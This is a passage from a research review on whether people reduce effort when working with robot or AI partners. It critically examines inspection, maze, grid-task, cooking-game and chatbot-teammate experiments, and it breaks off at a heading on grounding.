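In another task, Barefoot and colleagues had students make words out of the letters of a longer word, and those in groups clearly loafed. Students found 15.6 words in 651 seconds alone and 14.0 words in 550 seconds in a group. The rate was about the same in both conditions, but those in groups stopped earlier. Barefoot and colleagues then ran a second version to test whether people held back because others in the group had the same word. Each group member got a different arrangement of the same letters, such as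 MARBLE, RAMBLE or AMBLER, and learned that nobody else in the group had it. The gap in time shrank from 15% to 6%. The second version also came later and offered some students a bonus, so the different words may not explain all of the reduction.

If people loaf mostly by stopping early, they need a task they can stop. A pilot can't quit a 55-second flight after 40 seconds, so they would have to loaf in some less visible way, perhaps by looking ahead less or correcting the course less carefully.

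People can also loaf on the shared part of a job while working hard on their own. Barefoot and colleagues played students two tones per second, some to the left ear, some to the right and some to both. When two students each counted one side alone and shared the tones played to both ears, they made more errors on the shared tones (0.53 per series) than on their own (0.42). When the count was entirely individual or entirely shared, students did better with a partner. The researchers suggest that people who must divide limited attention give less of it to the shared task. However, the shared tones were always the ones played to both ears, which may be harder to count. If the researchers are right, loafing on a demanding task would look just like focusing on one's own part, and total effort might not fall.

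People sometimes loaf even on complex tasks. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, people mapped reports of storm damage, alone or in teams of various sizes. Members of the largest teams put in roughly 30% less effort than people who worked alone. The researchers estimated effort by counting each person's actions and weighting each kind of action by the average time it took. This method undercounts the effort of people who think longer than usual before acting, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

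In 1985, Jackson and Williams gave people simple or complex mazes on a computer and counted their scores either separately or together with a partner's. When the scores were pooled, people did worse on simple mazes but better on complex ones.

The explanation comes from research on how an audience affects performance. According to Robert Zajonc's 1965 theory, the presence of other people raises arousal, and arousal strengthens whatever response comes most readily. That helps when the ready response is right, as in a simple maze or a well-practiced skill. In a complex maze, the obvious turn is often wrong, so a calmer person does better. When scores are pooled, nobody can judge the individual, which reduces arousal. On this account, people relax on both kinds of maze, and relaxing happens to help on the complex ones.

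This complicates the usual summary that loafing shrinks when tasks get harder. If Jackson and Williams are right, people may loaf just as much on hard tasks without it hurting their scores. The result of Harkins and Petty is open to the same doubt. Students with a hard object may have produced the same number of ideas whether or not the ideas were pooled because they tried equally hard, or because those whose ideas were pooled tried less but made up for it by being more relaxed. People may also have tried harder on the complex mazes when a partner was depending on them, as the Collective Effort Model could predict, and the maze scores alone can't rule that out.

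Later work supports the idea that the effect of working with or near others depends on the task, but it doesn't settle what happens to effort. *Social loafing and social facilitation* (1989) describes another maze experiment, in which 64 students worked alone or near a confederate who played on a separate computer. Only some of the students' scores were identifiable. Performance depended on both the complexity of the task and the confederate's presence, broadly as a theory combining motivation with distraction had predicted. In *Better together?*, a recent experiment on assigning people to rooms, groups outperformed individuals on the simple problems, although earlier studies had found that groups have their advantage on complex ones. The experiment measured performance and mental load rather than loafing, and its result is a reason not to infer effort from whether a group does better or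 worse than individuals.

The arousal account predicts that if people feel less judged when they work with an AI partner, they will do worse on easy tasks and better on hard ones. In the spacecraft experiment, however, the shortfall was clearest on the harder rings.

### A partner who might find it anyway

In quality control, two inspectors often check the same part, and it is enough for either of them to find a fault. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes a version in which neither inspector knows what the other has found. The researchers expected both to loaf, because each person's work is redundant and hard to evaluate separately. Replacing one inspector with a robot gives the arrangement in the circuit-board study by Cymek and colleagues.

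Let *p* be the chance that a person finds a fault and *q* the chance that the partner does. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Now suppose that trying harder raises the person's own chance by an amount Δ. The pair's chance rises by

Δ × (1 − *q*)

A person's extra effort therefore raises the pair's chance of finding a fault by the increase in the person's own chance times the partner's chance of missing it. If extra effort on an easy task raises the person's chance by 0.3 and the partner finds 90% of faults, the pair's chance rises by only 0.03. The partner would have caught 90% of the additional faults anyway.

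Suppose the same effort raises the person's chance of success by only 0.2 on a hard task. If the partner's success rate drops to 50%, the pair's chance of success rises by 0.10, more than three times as much as on the easy task. If the partner's rate stays at 90%, the pair's chance rises by only 0.02. Extra effort helps the pair more on the hard task than on the easy one whenever the partner's success rate on the hard task is below 85%.

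So the loafing view predicts more effort on hard tasks if people expect their partner to struggle, and slightly less if they expect it to cope. Most people struggle with roughly the same things. A person who finds a fault hard to see can assume that a colleague does too, which would explain why difficulty reduced loafing in Harkins and Petty's experiments. A person's own difficulty is a poor guide to how an AI will do, because some things that are hard for people are easy for machines. Someone who believes that the AI will cope has a fifth as much to gain from effort on the hard task as someone with a struggling human partner (0.02 against 0.10), even if the two partners seem equally good on easy tasks. This is the best version of the loafing view for AI, and it can explain why a gap between human and AI teams would grow with difficulty.

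The prediction that people loaf more on harder tasks depends on people believing that the AI stays reliable where they become unreliable. If they instead believe that AI systems handle routine cases and fail on unusual ones, the same formula predicts more effort with an AI on hard tasks.

The formula also separates loafing from ordinary discouragement. Alone, the person would gain 0.30 from extra effort on the easy task and 0.20 on the hard one. A partner who always finds 90% reduces both gains to a tenth, or 0.03 and 0.02. The gain is smaller on the hard task only because trying helps less there, which would discourage someone working alone just as much. A partner would reduce the value of effort by a larger proportion on the hard task only if people expected it to do better there than on the easy one, or at least to catch more of the faults that their own extra effort would reveal.

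The assumption of independence matters for this last condition. Extra effort is worth less than the formula gives if it turns up mostly faults that the partner would catch anyway, and more if a person and an AI tend to miss different things. The calculation also leaves out the burden of effort, which may be greater on a hard task. People surely don't compute any of this; they only need a rough sense of whether their partner will catch the faults.

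If *both* partners have to succeed, the person's extra effort helps only when the partner does its part, so it is worth Δ × *q*.

| Task and partner | Gain from effort when working alone | Gain if either partner can succeed | Gain if both must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, partner succeeds 90% of the time | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Hard task, partner drops to 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard task, partner stays at 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

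When both partners must succeed, people have reason to try harder with a reliable partner and to give up with one who fails on hard tasks. Social compensation can't help much, because no amount of effort on their own part of the task replaces the part their partner failed to do.

The spacecraft task is mostly of this kind, since no pilot could take over another's controls, so confidence in Alice gave the steering pilots no reason to loaf. To loaf, they would have had to expect Alice to fail on the small rings, which fits poorly with their growing trust.

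## Loafing experiments with robots and AI assistants

When either partner can catch a fault, extra effort adds almost nothing if the other partner is reliable. Quality control is therefore a good place to look for loafing with a machine. Cymek and colleagues had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, either alone or after a robot arm called Panda had checked them.

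Each student went through 320 pictures in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The program blurred every picture except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board a student uncovered and how long it took. Students in the robot group saw red marks around the defects that Panda had supposedly found. They had to mark any defects it had missed and remove any wrong marks. Panda actually only moved a webcam over trays of boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks in advance. Every defect was marked in the first three blocks, but five were left unmarked in the fourth, so Panda appeared to have found 94.8% of the defects overall.

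Students in the robot group found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet the robot group had worked just as hard by every direct measure. Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11. Afterwards, both said they had put in a lot of effort, felt responsible for the task and done a very good job.

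The students' steady effort is arguably more surprising than the missed defects. For three blocks Panda caught every defect, so careful searching added nothing to the team's result. The students also worked at their own pace, so they could presumably have skimmed and finished early instead of searching for about 90 minutes.

### Looking without seeing

Cymek and colleagues think that the students in the robot group kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They point to an earlier experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In another study, airline pilots looked at the display of the active flight mode without noticing that the mode was wrong for the situation.

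If this is what happened, a manager who tracked only time and coverage would see nothing wrong. But Cymek and colleagues inferred attention from the combination of more misses and unchanged effort rather than measuring it, and the evidence for both is somewhat weak.

Their statistical tests of area and time leave out the fourth block, the only one with unmarked defects. Their chart shows similar search times in that block too, but an average over 80 boards can hide a difference on the few with unmarked defects. The robot group must also have spent some of its time checking red marks, which may have left less for the rest of the board. The researchers posted their data, so someone could compare the groups on the 59 boards in each block that had no defects and so no marks for either group.

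The experiment was also small, with 42 people. If the robot had reduced effort by 0.44 standard deviations, the average loafing effect in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the reduction about seven times in ten.

The reported P value of 0.029 for misses fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Cymek and colleagues did predict the direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. They also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, which may have attracted different kinds of people.

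Scores in the robot group also varied widely around the average of 3.3. Their standard deviation was 1.6, but it would have been about 1.1 if every student had had the same two-in-three chance of finding each defect. It seems that some students kept finding nearly all the defects while others found very few, so the description "slightly less attentive" may fit hardly any of them.

### Defects that almost never appear

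The misses could also have a cause other than working with a partner, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times the share of targets when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

In the circuit-board experiment, about one board in four had a defect, and students working alone had to find them all. For students in the robot group, the first 240 boards had no unmarked defects and the last 80 had only five. The two groups therefore differed both in whether they had a partner and in how often there was a defect left to find.

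On the five critical defects, the students working alone missed 15% and the robot group missed 34%. Rarity alone could account for this gap. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30 or 40% just because targets became rarer.

It would also account for the unchanged search times. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory in which a searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence it takes to call something a target and one for how long to search before giving up. Most of the evidence they review indicates that people demand more evidence when targets are rare. They can then look straight at a faint scratch for as long as before and still dismiss it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also concludes that people who miss rare targets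 in dynamic search are not giving up too early. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those also caused more false alarms.

One weakness of this explanation is that the students got no feedback. In some recent tasks, such as spotting road hazards, people became worse at finding rare targets only when they learned whether their answers were right. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, still found the effect without giving feedback. Panda's marks may also have worked as a kind of feedback, since for 240 boards they matched what a careful student found.

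Dewis and colleagues also make it harder to separate the effects of rarity and motivation. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Motivation may matter too, because *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the effect.

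A partner that catches everything may make the work boring, so people's minds wander. Cymek and colleagues propose something close to this. But it would be disengagement rather than social loafing, because someone working alone on boards with almost no defects would lose focus too.

The marks could also have misled people directly, since an unmarked board looks as if it has passed inspection. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that correct computer-generated marks help people search, but incorrect ones cause them to miss targets. In her experiments, people missed fewer targets when they saw the marks only after searching, and they raised no more false alarms.

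An extra group working alone, on boards where defects are as rare as the unmarked ones were for the robot group, would help a lot to separate these explanations. If its members also missed a third of the last five defects, the robot would not be needed to explain the robot group's misses.

### The same trap with a human partner

Cymek's 2024 experiments on double inspection by humans come fairly close to that comparison. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people searched grainy, mammogram-like pictures for the letter E while ignoring Fs. Only 10% of the pictures contained an E, so targets were also rare for people working alone.

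In the second experiment, some people acted as second inspectors and saw marks that a first inspector had supposedly made. The marks were complete for three blocks and then stopped. In the fourth block, second inspectors found 3.05 of nine targets, and people working alone found 3.21, a negligible difference.

We would expect this result if rarity caused most of the gap in the robot experiment, but also if people slack off behind a robot and not behind a person. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right. The letters were much harder to find than the defects, and the frame around the pictures changed color to press people to hurry. When the human partner failed, all the marks disappeared, whereas Panda went on marking 19 of the 24 defects. A partner's failure is easier to notice when they suddenly find nothing, and Cymek thinks the second inspectors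 did notice, because they did not cut back their search in the last block as the others did. With 19 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

Second inspectors raised an average of 0.42 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. This is a small hint that they demanded more evidence before calling something a target, but they also had less reason to click on anything while someone else seemed to be finding all the targets.

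Whether the search times look like loafing depends on the comparison. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per picture, clearly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent, which looks like loafing. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not reliably different from either group. If anything, the first inspectors spent extra time, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks.

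### Cotton balls

In the earlier gift-bag experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people worked in six-minute trials. According to Cymek and colleagues, each person filled bags once alone, while a robot did the same job separately, and once sharing a collection box with a partner. The partner was a human for some people and the robot for others. Onnasch and Panayotidis expected people to loaf most with the robot because they would feel less judged by it.

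The numbers of bags and mistakes did not differ between working alone and working with either partner, but people tended to report the least effort with the robot. In the circuit-board experiment, by contrast, results were worse and reported effort did not differ. A strong and simple loafing effect with robots should have appeared in the same kind of measure both times. Onnasch and Panayotidis suspected that their measures were too insensitive, or that people hardly noticed they were in a team.

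### Chatbots as teammates

Experiments with AI assistants tell us less about loafing, because several of them include nobody who worked without one.

Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, asked 102 people to read test reports on five small cars and judge whether a company should buy them, with help from a simple text chatbot. The researchers conclude that people loaf with such assistants, but everyone in the experiment had the assistant, so their effort can't be compared with that of people working without one.

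The study measured loafing with a questionnaire. Some items described low effort, such as having only skimmed the material, but people also scored higher if they agreed that the assistant helped them finish faster or made the task easier. Someone who worked hard with a useful assistant would therefore score as a loafer on those items. People asked the chatbot an average of nearly six questions about each car, which suggests they weren't idle.

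People's loafing scores correlated at 0.34 with how much they said they generally loaf in teams, and at 0.71 with how much responsibility for the result they gave to the assistant. These correlations can identify who relied on the assistant most, but they can't show that having it made anyone try less. Stieglitz and colleagues also propose the term "smart loafing" for reducing effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently, which is hard to distinguish from using a tool for its intended purpose.

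People don't always hand responsibility to the machine. In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank loan processing. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the human team member's responsibility at 48 when the teammate was an AI and at 41 when it was another person. The difference is small (0.24 standard deviations), but it goes against the idea that people hold a human less responsible when the partner is an AI. Judging who is to blame for harm is different from deciding how hard to work, so these results don't settle what happens to effort.

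In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied how prominent an AI was in a conversation. Eighteen pairs of people who already knew each other held video discussions with a talking agent called Lisa, on subjects such as the layout of a school on Mars. Lisa was either "at the table" and able to speak at any time, at the edge until someone invited it in, or available only in private side rooms. One person in each pair was told to hold a strong preference, and the other had a flexible one.

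Only people with strong preferences reported different amounts of loafing depending on where Lisa was, and they reported the least when she sat at the table. The evidence is thin. The paper gives a P value of 0.046, but its test statistic (a chi-square of 5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to 0.056. The text also contradicts a chart caption on whether people loafed less or more when Lisa waited at the edge. In the side rooms, pairs often divided the questions and collected answers in parallel, so some of the loafing they reported may have been a sensible division of labor.

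Every pair had Lisa in some form, so the experiment can't show whether an AI reduces effort compared with having none. People with flexible preferences reported a higher mental load with Lisa at the table than with Lisa at the edge. This hints that effort and strain can rise together, and that an arrangement that keeps one person involved may tire the other.

In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had 28 people brainstorm and evaluate ideas in groups of four, with help from a language-model chatbot. They conclude that AI "does not inherently increase social loafing". Some people handed work over to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The account of how people used the chatbot is useful, but the conclusion about loafing is much less secure. Members of a group influence one another, so the seven groups provided, in effect, only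 seven observations, and only a very large increase in loafing would have stood out.

*Idle Minds* (Elshan, de Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which the effect of an AI teammate on loafing depended on how present the AI seemed and on people's "knowledge self-efficacy", roughly their confidence that they know something useful. A hard task may lower that confidence by convincing people that they have little to add, so the same AI could affect them differently on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is speculation, but it would be simple to test.

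*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes a larger project, one of the newest, with two studies of 400 people each. One study was on screening venture capital investments and the other on moderating online content. Some people were told that the AI was an analytical tool and others that it was a teammate. Those told it was a teammate loafed more. The second study also varied how accountable people were, to see whether accountability counteracts the effect. Both groups had an AI, so the design tests how the word "teammate" affects effort, and people might loaf with a "tool" too.

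This result seems to conflict with that of Johnson and colleagues, who linked a more teammate-like AI to less loafing rather than more. But in their experiment, another person was always in the conversation. Participants said they treated Lisa more politely because their human partner was watching, and perhaps they also worked harder for that reason.

In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use "loafing" differently, to mean mindlessly following a machine's recommendations out of reluctance to think them through. This is closer to overreliance, and it can happen whether or not people pool their work.

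### Nobody made the task harder

None of the experiments with machine partners described here deliberately compared an easy version of a task with a hard one. The table lists the closest comparison in each experiment whose methods are clear enough to judge. It also includes the human double inspection.

| Experiment | Comparison | Measures of effort | Nearest thing to a change in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
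| Circuit boards (Cymek and colleagues) | Working alone beside the robot | Area uncovered, search time, self-report | Time on task |
| Gift bags (Onnasch and Panayotidis) | Working alone; human partner | Bags filled and mistakes (indirect), self-report | None |
| Human double inspection (Cymek) | Working alone | Area uncovered, search time, self-report | Time on task |
| Car reports (Stieglitz and colleagues) | None | Self-report | People's own knowledge of cars |
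| Video discussions (Johnson and colleagues) | Other positions for the AI | Self-report | Three kinds of discussion, always in the same order |

Time on task is a poor substitute for difficulty because people get tired and bored as they work, but also more skilled. Nosratabadi examined whether the effect of calling an AI a "teammate" depends on how subjective the task is. Subjective judgments may feel harder, but people's effort could also change because nobody can prove the AI wrong.

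Comparing two sets of experiments with human partners gives the best hint about the effect of difficulty. In 2022, Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had people check the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. When the first inspector was nearly always right and the second inspector could see the results, the second inspector checked much less than people working alone and missed more faulty products. In the later letter-search experiments, people had only one task, and there was no reliable sign that second inspectors worked less than people working alone. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in 2022 made people more willing to leave the checking to their partner.

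If that is right, a heavier workload increases loafing. This need not contradict the classic finding that loafing shrinks on difficult tasks, because two additional tasks keep people busy without giving them a reason to doubt their partner, as a hard-to-see fault does. Overload, the obvious alternative explanation, does not fit the results well. If the second inspectors had run out of capacity, we would expect them to have put the effort they saved into the task for which they alone were responsible, but they did not.

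Cymek warns that the two sets of experiments differ in several respects besides workload. In the chemical task, for example, a warning covered the whole product, so participants had to check every reading to verify it, whereas a mark on a picture showed exactly where to look. She recommends running the same inspection with and without parallel tasks. To show how harder work affects people with a machine partner, such an experiment would also need to replace the first inspector with a robot and include both faint and obvious defects.

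## The view that a machine partner removes social reasons to work hard

People often work harder because of the person they are working with. They may want to impress that person, earn them money, avoid letting them down or finish ahead of them. Economists call these reasons social incentives. A machine partner provides none of them, so people may try less with a machine even if it does the job as well as a colleague would.

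Loafing means that people work less hard when their work is pooled than when it is counted separately. The social view instead predicts that people work less hard with a machine partner than with a human one, even when both partners produce the same output and everyone's work is counted separately.

If people perform worse with a machine than with an equally skilled person, that does not prove they lack social reasons to work hard. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) describes a University of Newcastle study in which people played a game like Pong with another person or with an AI player of matched skill. The all-human teams did better, and the article attributes this to people's ability to read their partner and adjust. To test whether people try less with a machine, researchers need a task in which partners hardly have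 to adjust to each other.

### Colored squares on an assembly line

The working paper *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2019) used a task of that kind. Three workers in a line copied a colored pattern onto a grid of 49 squares. The first had 12 seconds to fill in the blue squares, then passed the grid to the second for the yellow squares, who passed it to the third for the green ones. A correct square was worth 1¢ and a wrong one cost 1¢. After 23 grids, the program shuffled everyone into new groups and positions, and they did this five times. Since each worker had a separate color, a slow worker did not hold up the next one. Mistakes could get in the way, but only 1.5% of the filled squares were wrong.

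Half of the 192 participants worked in groups of three people, and the other half in groups of two people and a "robot", a computer program with no body. The researchers set the robot to fill in, miss and get wrong as many squares as the average person. People knew its place in the line and that it could make mistakes. Within each half, some people earned a piece rate, the value of their own squares, and others earned team pay, a third of the group's total.

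People with a robot in their group produced 8.3¢ less per period (P = 0.024). That is about 2% of the average of roughly 350¢, or one square in every three grids. The difference is small, but the task left little room for a bigger one, since a perfect worker would have produced only about 376¢.

The experiment also partly tests loafing, because team pay pools the money and the piece rate does not. People produced only 1.8¢ less under team pay, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis excludes two people on team pay who browsed the web instead of working, but including them does not change the overall findings. Dislike of the robot doesn't seem to explain the shortfall either, because people with and without one reported similar levels of pleasure, arousal and control.

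The researchers point out that the result could mean that people respond to other people but not to robots. Because nobody in the main experiment worked entirely alone, the experiment can't show whether the robot lowered effort or the human co-workers raised it.

### Altruism, envy and being watched

In the researchers' model, the pay scheme should matter because it determines whether a worker's effort earns money for others. Under team pay, each correct square earns every member of the group a third of a cent. Suppose a worker values a cent for another person half as much as a cent for herself, and a cent for a program not at all. With two human co-workers, a square is worth 0.67¢ to her (⅓ + ½ × ⅔). If a program replaces one of them, it is worth 0.50¢ (⅓ + ½ × ⅓), a quarter less. To a selfish worker, it is worth 0.33¢ either way. Under the piece rate, a worker's squares earn nothing for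 anyone else, so altruism has no effect on her work.

Envy should matter only under the piece rate, because under team pay everyone in a group earns the same. Someone who hates earning less than others has a reason to keep up with a fast colleague but, in the model, not with a fast program. The third motive is social pressure, defined in the model as reluctance to be seen costing someone else money. The next worker in line sees what the previous one left undone, but loses money from it only under team pay.

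To separate altruism from envy, Corgnet and colleagues asked people after the task to make four choices about dividing money between themselves and another person. They classed people as altruistic if they chose the best division for the other person at least three times, and as envious if they consistently refused to end up with less than the other person. To measure social pressure, they looked at people who worked second in the robot groups, followed by either a person or the robot.

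| Motive | Effect of the robot where the motive should matter | Effect where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | −15.8¢ (altruists, team pay) | −6.0¢ (others, team pay) |
| Envy | −18.6¢ (envious people, piece rate) | +0.2¢ (others, piece rate) |
| Social pressure | −35.5¢ (robot next in line, team pay) | −5.4¢ (robot next in line, piece rate) |

The researchers emphasize that each effect in the middle column is statistically significant and its counterpart on the right is not. As with the rings in the spacecraft experiment, this doesn't show that the two effects differ. Their standard errors allow a rough test of the difference for each motive. For altruism, the difference is about 10¢ with a standard error of 14¢, which is almost uninformative. For envy, it is 19¢ with a standard error of 9¢, which is suggestive but rests on only 41 envious people. The evidence is strongest for social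 pressure, where the difference is 30¢ with a standard error of about 13¢.

In that comparison, people might have been reacting to the worker before them, whose grid they received. Each robot group had only one robot, so a person with the robot after them always had a human before them, and vice versa. But if the grid they received was simply easier or harder to work on, output should also have differed under the piece rate, and it hardly did.

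The effect of social pressure is large enough to account for much of the 9.6¢ total shortfall under team pay. People in second position, with the robot next, make up a sixth of the human positions in the robot groups. Their loss of 35.5¢ averages out to about 6¢ across all those human positions. If this holds up, whether a person receives the work matters more than whether the team includes a machine.

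The published article, *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), calls the robots "algorithms" and states that people underperform with them, especially under team incentives. The 2019 figures barely support "especially". The shortfall was 9.6¢ under team pay (P = 0.057) and 7.5¢ under the piece rate (P = 0.18), and the 2¢ difference could easily be chance. The model doesn't require a large difference anyway, since envy can give people a reason to work hard under the piece rate, as altruism and social pressure do under team pay.

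### A new player in the kitchen

The other main experiment, *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), used a task that depends heavily on coordination. Its 110 two-person teams played a cooking game on a Nintendo console. Two teams shared each screen and had a minute per round to fetch ingredients for a recipe without running into one another. After six of the twelve rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams.

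In a 2024 Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board*, Kogut reports that the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round alone, compared with 6.4 for the average person. But in the first round after the switch, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone in the last.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report more coordination failures, less trust and less individual effort in teams with an AI. According to Columbia Business School, people in these teams anticipated one another's movements less well during the game and bumped into other players more often. The evidence for reduced effort, as Kogut describes it in the interview, comes from surveys halfway through and at the end. Someone who keeps colliding with a teammate will collect fewer ingredients however hard they try, and after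 a frustrating game they may also say that they tried less. The reported drop in effort could therefore be a result of poor coordination.

The recovery between rounds seven and twelve is hard to explain if the loss came from having nobody to impress, since the teammate was still an AI. People hadn't come to like it either. They were more suspicious of AI after playing with it, and 84% of those surveyed preferred their human teammates, even though the AI was more productive and the whole team shared any bonus. It seems more likely that people learned to work around the AI while still disliking it.

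Players at all skill levels disliked working with the AI, but output fell significantly only in teams of low or medium skill. The best players' teams collected slightly more with it, so dislike alone didn't make people play worse.

Still, the recovery does not rule out a lasting loss of effort. If a team's score were the sum of what its members collect alone, two average people would collect 12.8 ingredients and a person with the AI would collect 13.9. A human-AI team that only matches an all-human team would then be about 8% below its potential. Solo scores may not carry over to team play, but some of this shortfall could come from the person leaving more of the work to the AI.

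Replacing any member disrupts a team, so comparing teams given an AI with unchanged teams can't show how much of the loss was due to the AI. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) anticipated this. Their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, for a study of how an AI disrupts a team's routines, proposed giving some teams a new human player instead. A revised design in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists record their plans, assigned a third of teams an AI, a third a new person and a third no change. The relevant comparison for the social view is between teams given an AI and teams given a new person, but the 8% figure comes from the comparison with unchanged teams.

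When the interviewer asked whether any new player would have had the same effect, Kogut pointed to the neighboring teams. All-human teams that shared a screen with an AI also did worse in the first round after the switch, a spillover that he describes as unique to AI. This supports the coordination explanation more than the loss of social incentives, because the neighbors still had the same human partner to impress and help, but now had an unfamiliar player moving around the same kitchen.

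### Happier with a chatbot

Unlike the game's AI, a language model can offer encouragement. A large field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble suggests that people may enjoy working with one. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, 791 professionals spent a day in 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group differed from people who worked alone without AI.

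| Group | Rise in positive emotions | Change in negative emotions | Quality of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 | +0.37 |
| Pair with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 | +0.39 |

A person working alone with AI did about as well as a human pair. People who worked with AI also felt better about the task. Positive emotions were enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and negative ones were anxiety, frustration and distress.

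The Procter & Gamble experiment is good evidence against the claim that working with a machine has to be dispiriting, but weaker evidence against the claim that people try less, because it did not measure effort directly. In the experiment with colored squares, output fell without any detectable change in mood, so better mood doesn't guarantee more effort. Many people at Procter & Gamble submitted solutions in which the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences. They may have worked hard on their prompts and checked the answers carefully, or just pasted in what they got.

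People using AI were also worse at choosing among their own ideas. About 37% of them developed the best of their five ideas, compared with about half of the pairs without AI. The researchers suggest that the AI's approval may have weakened people's judgment, that people may have thought less deeply about ideas they had not developed alone, or that relying on AI may have reduced their effort.

The experiment also removed few social incentives. The pairs with AI still had two people, and everyone knew that the best proposals would go to business unit leaders. The closest test of replacing a colleague with AI compares people working alone with AI to people in pairs without it, and those working alone with AI reported at least as much positive emotion. Some of that emotion may have come from the fun of trying a new tool, since people had signed up partly to learn about generative AI and only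 those with AI got an hour of training in it.

### What the social view predicts for harder tasks

The social view gives a fairly definite prediction about whether the gap should grow as tasks get harder, but only when combined with a theory of effort such as Brehm's. In Brehm's theory, people make the effort a task requires as long as success seems possible and worth it. Social incentives raise the amount of effort that success is worth.

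Suppose someone is willing to put in up to 6 units of effort with a machine and up to 8 with a person. If the task takes 4 units, they put in 4 with either partner, so their effort doesn't differ. If it takes 7, they keep going with the person but give up with the machine. If it takes 9, they give up with both. The difference in effort should therefore be small on easy tasks, largest on tasks that are hard but feasible, and small again on tasks that seem hopeless.

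The spacecraft results look a little like this, with a small gap on easy rings and larger gaps on harder ones, but the estimates are too uncertain to count as support. The extra trackpad presses don't suggest that people with Alice had given up. They also still had a human teammate to let down, as did people in the groups with colored squares, where a machine also replaced only one of two human partners.

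Working with a person can also make hard tasks harder. If an audience makes people tense, and tension hurts performance on complex tasks, a machine partner could improve performance on the hardest ones even while it makes people less willing to try. Measuring only output would miss both effects if they canceled out.

Neither the experiment with colored squares nor the console game varied the difficulty of the task. Corgnet and colleagues gave everyone 12 seconds per grid and nearly the same number of squares. In an earlier pilot, people had 13 seconds and scored so close to perfect that differences between groups would have been hard to detect, so the researchers shortened the time. In the console game, the recipes and the one-minute limit stayed the same. The larger losses of weaker players might be an effect of difficulty, because the game is harder for them, but weaker players may also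 be slower to adapt to any new teammate.

Researchers could easily adapt the grid task by giving people 14, 12 or 9 seconds and adjusting the robot for each time limit so that it still performs like the average person. With 9 seconds, nobody would get close to a perfect score, so a drop in effort could show up in the scores. Researchers would also need a group of people working alone, to test whether a human partner increases effort or a machine partner reduces it, and a measure of whether people think they can still succeed.

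## The view that people turn to their own part because coordinating with an AI is costly

The pilots in the spacecraft experiment spoke for less time but pressed their controls more often when Alice was aboard. Neither loafing nor a loss of social incentives explains this combination well. A third view fits better: people keep working but stop coordinating, because reaching a shared understanding with an AI takes more effort than it is worth. On this view, they put the effort they save into their own part of the task, where it produces results more reliably.

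### Grounding

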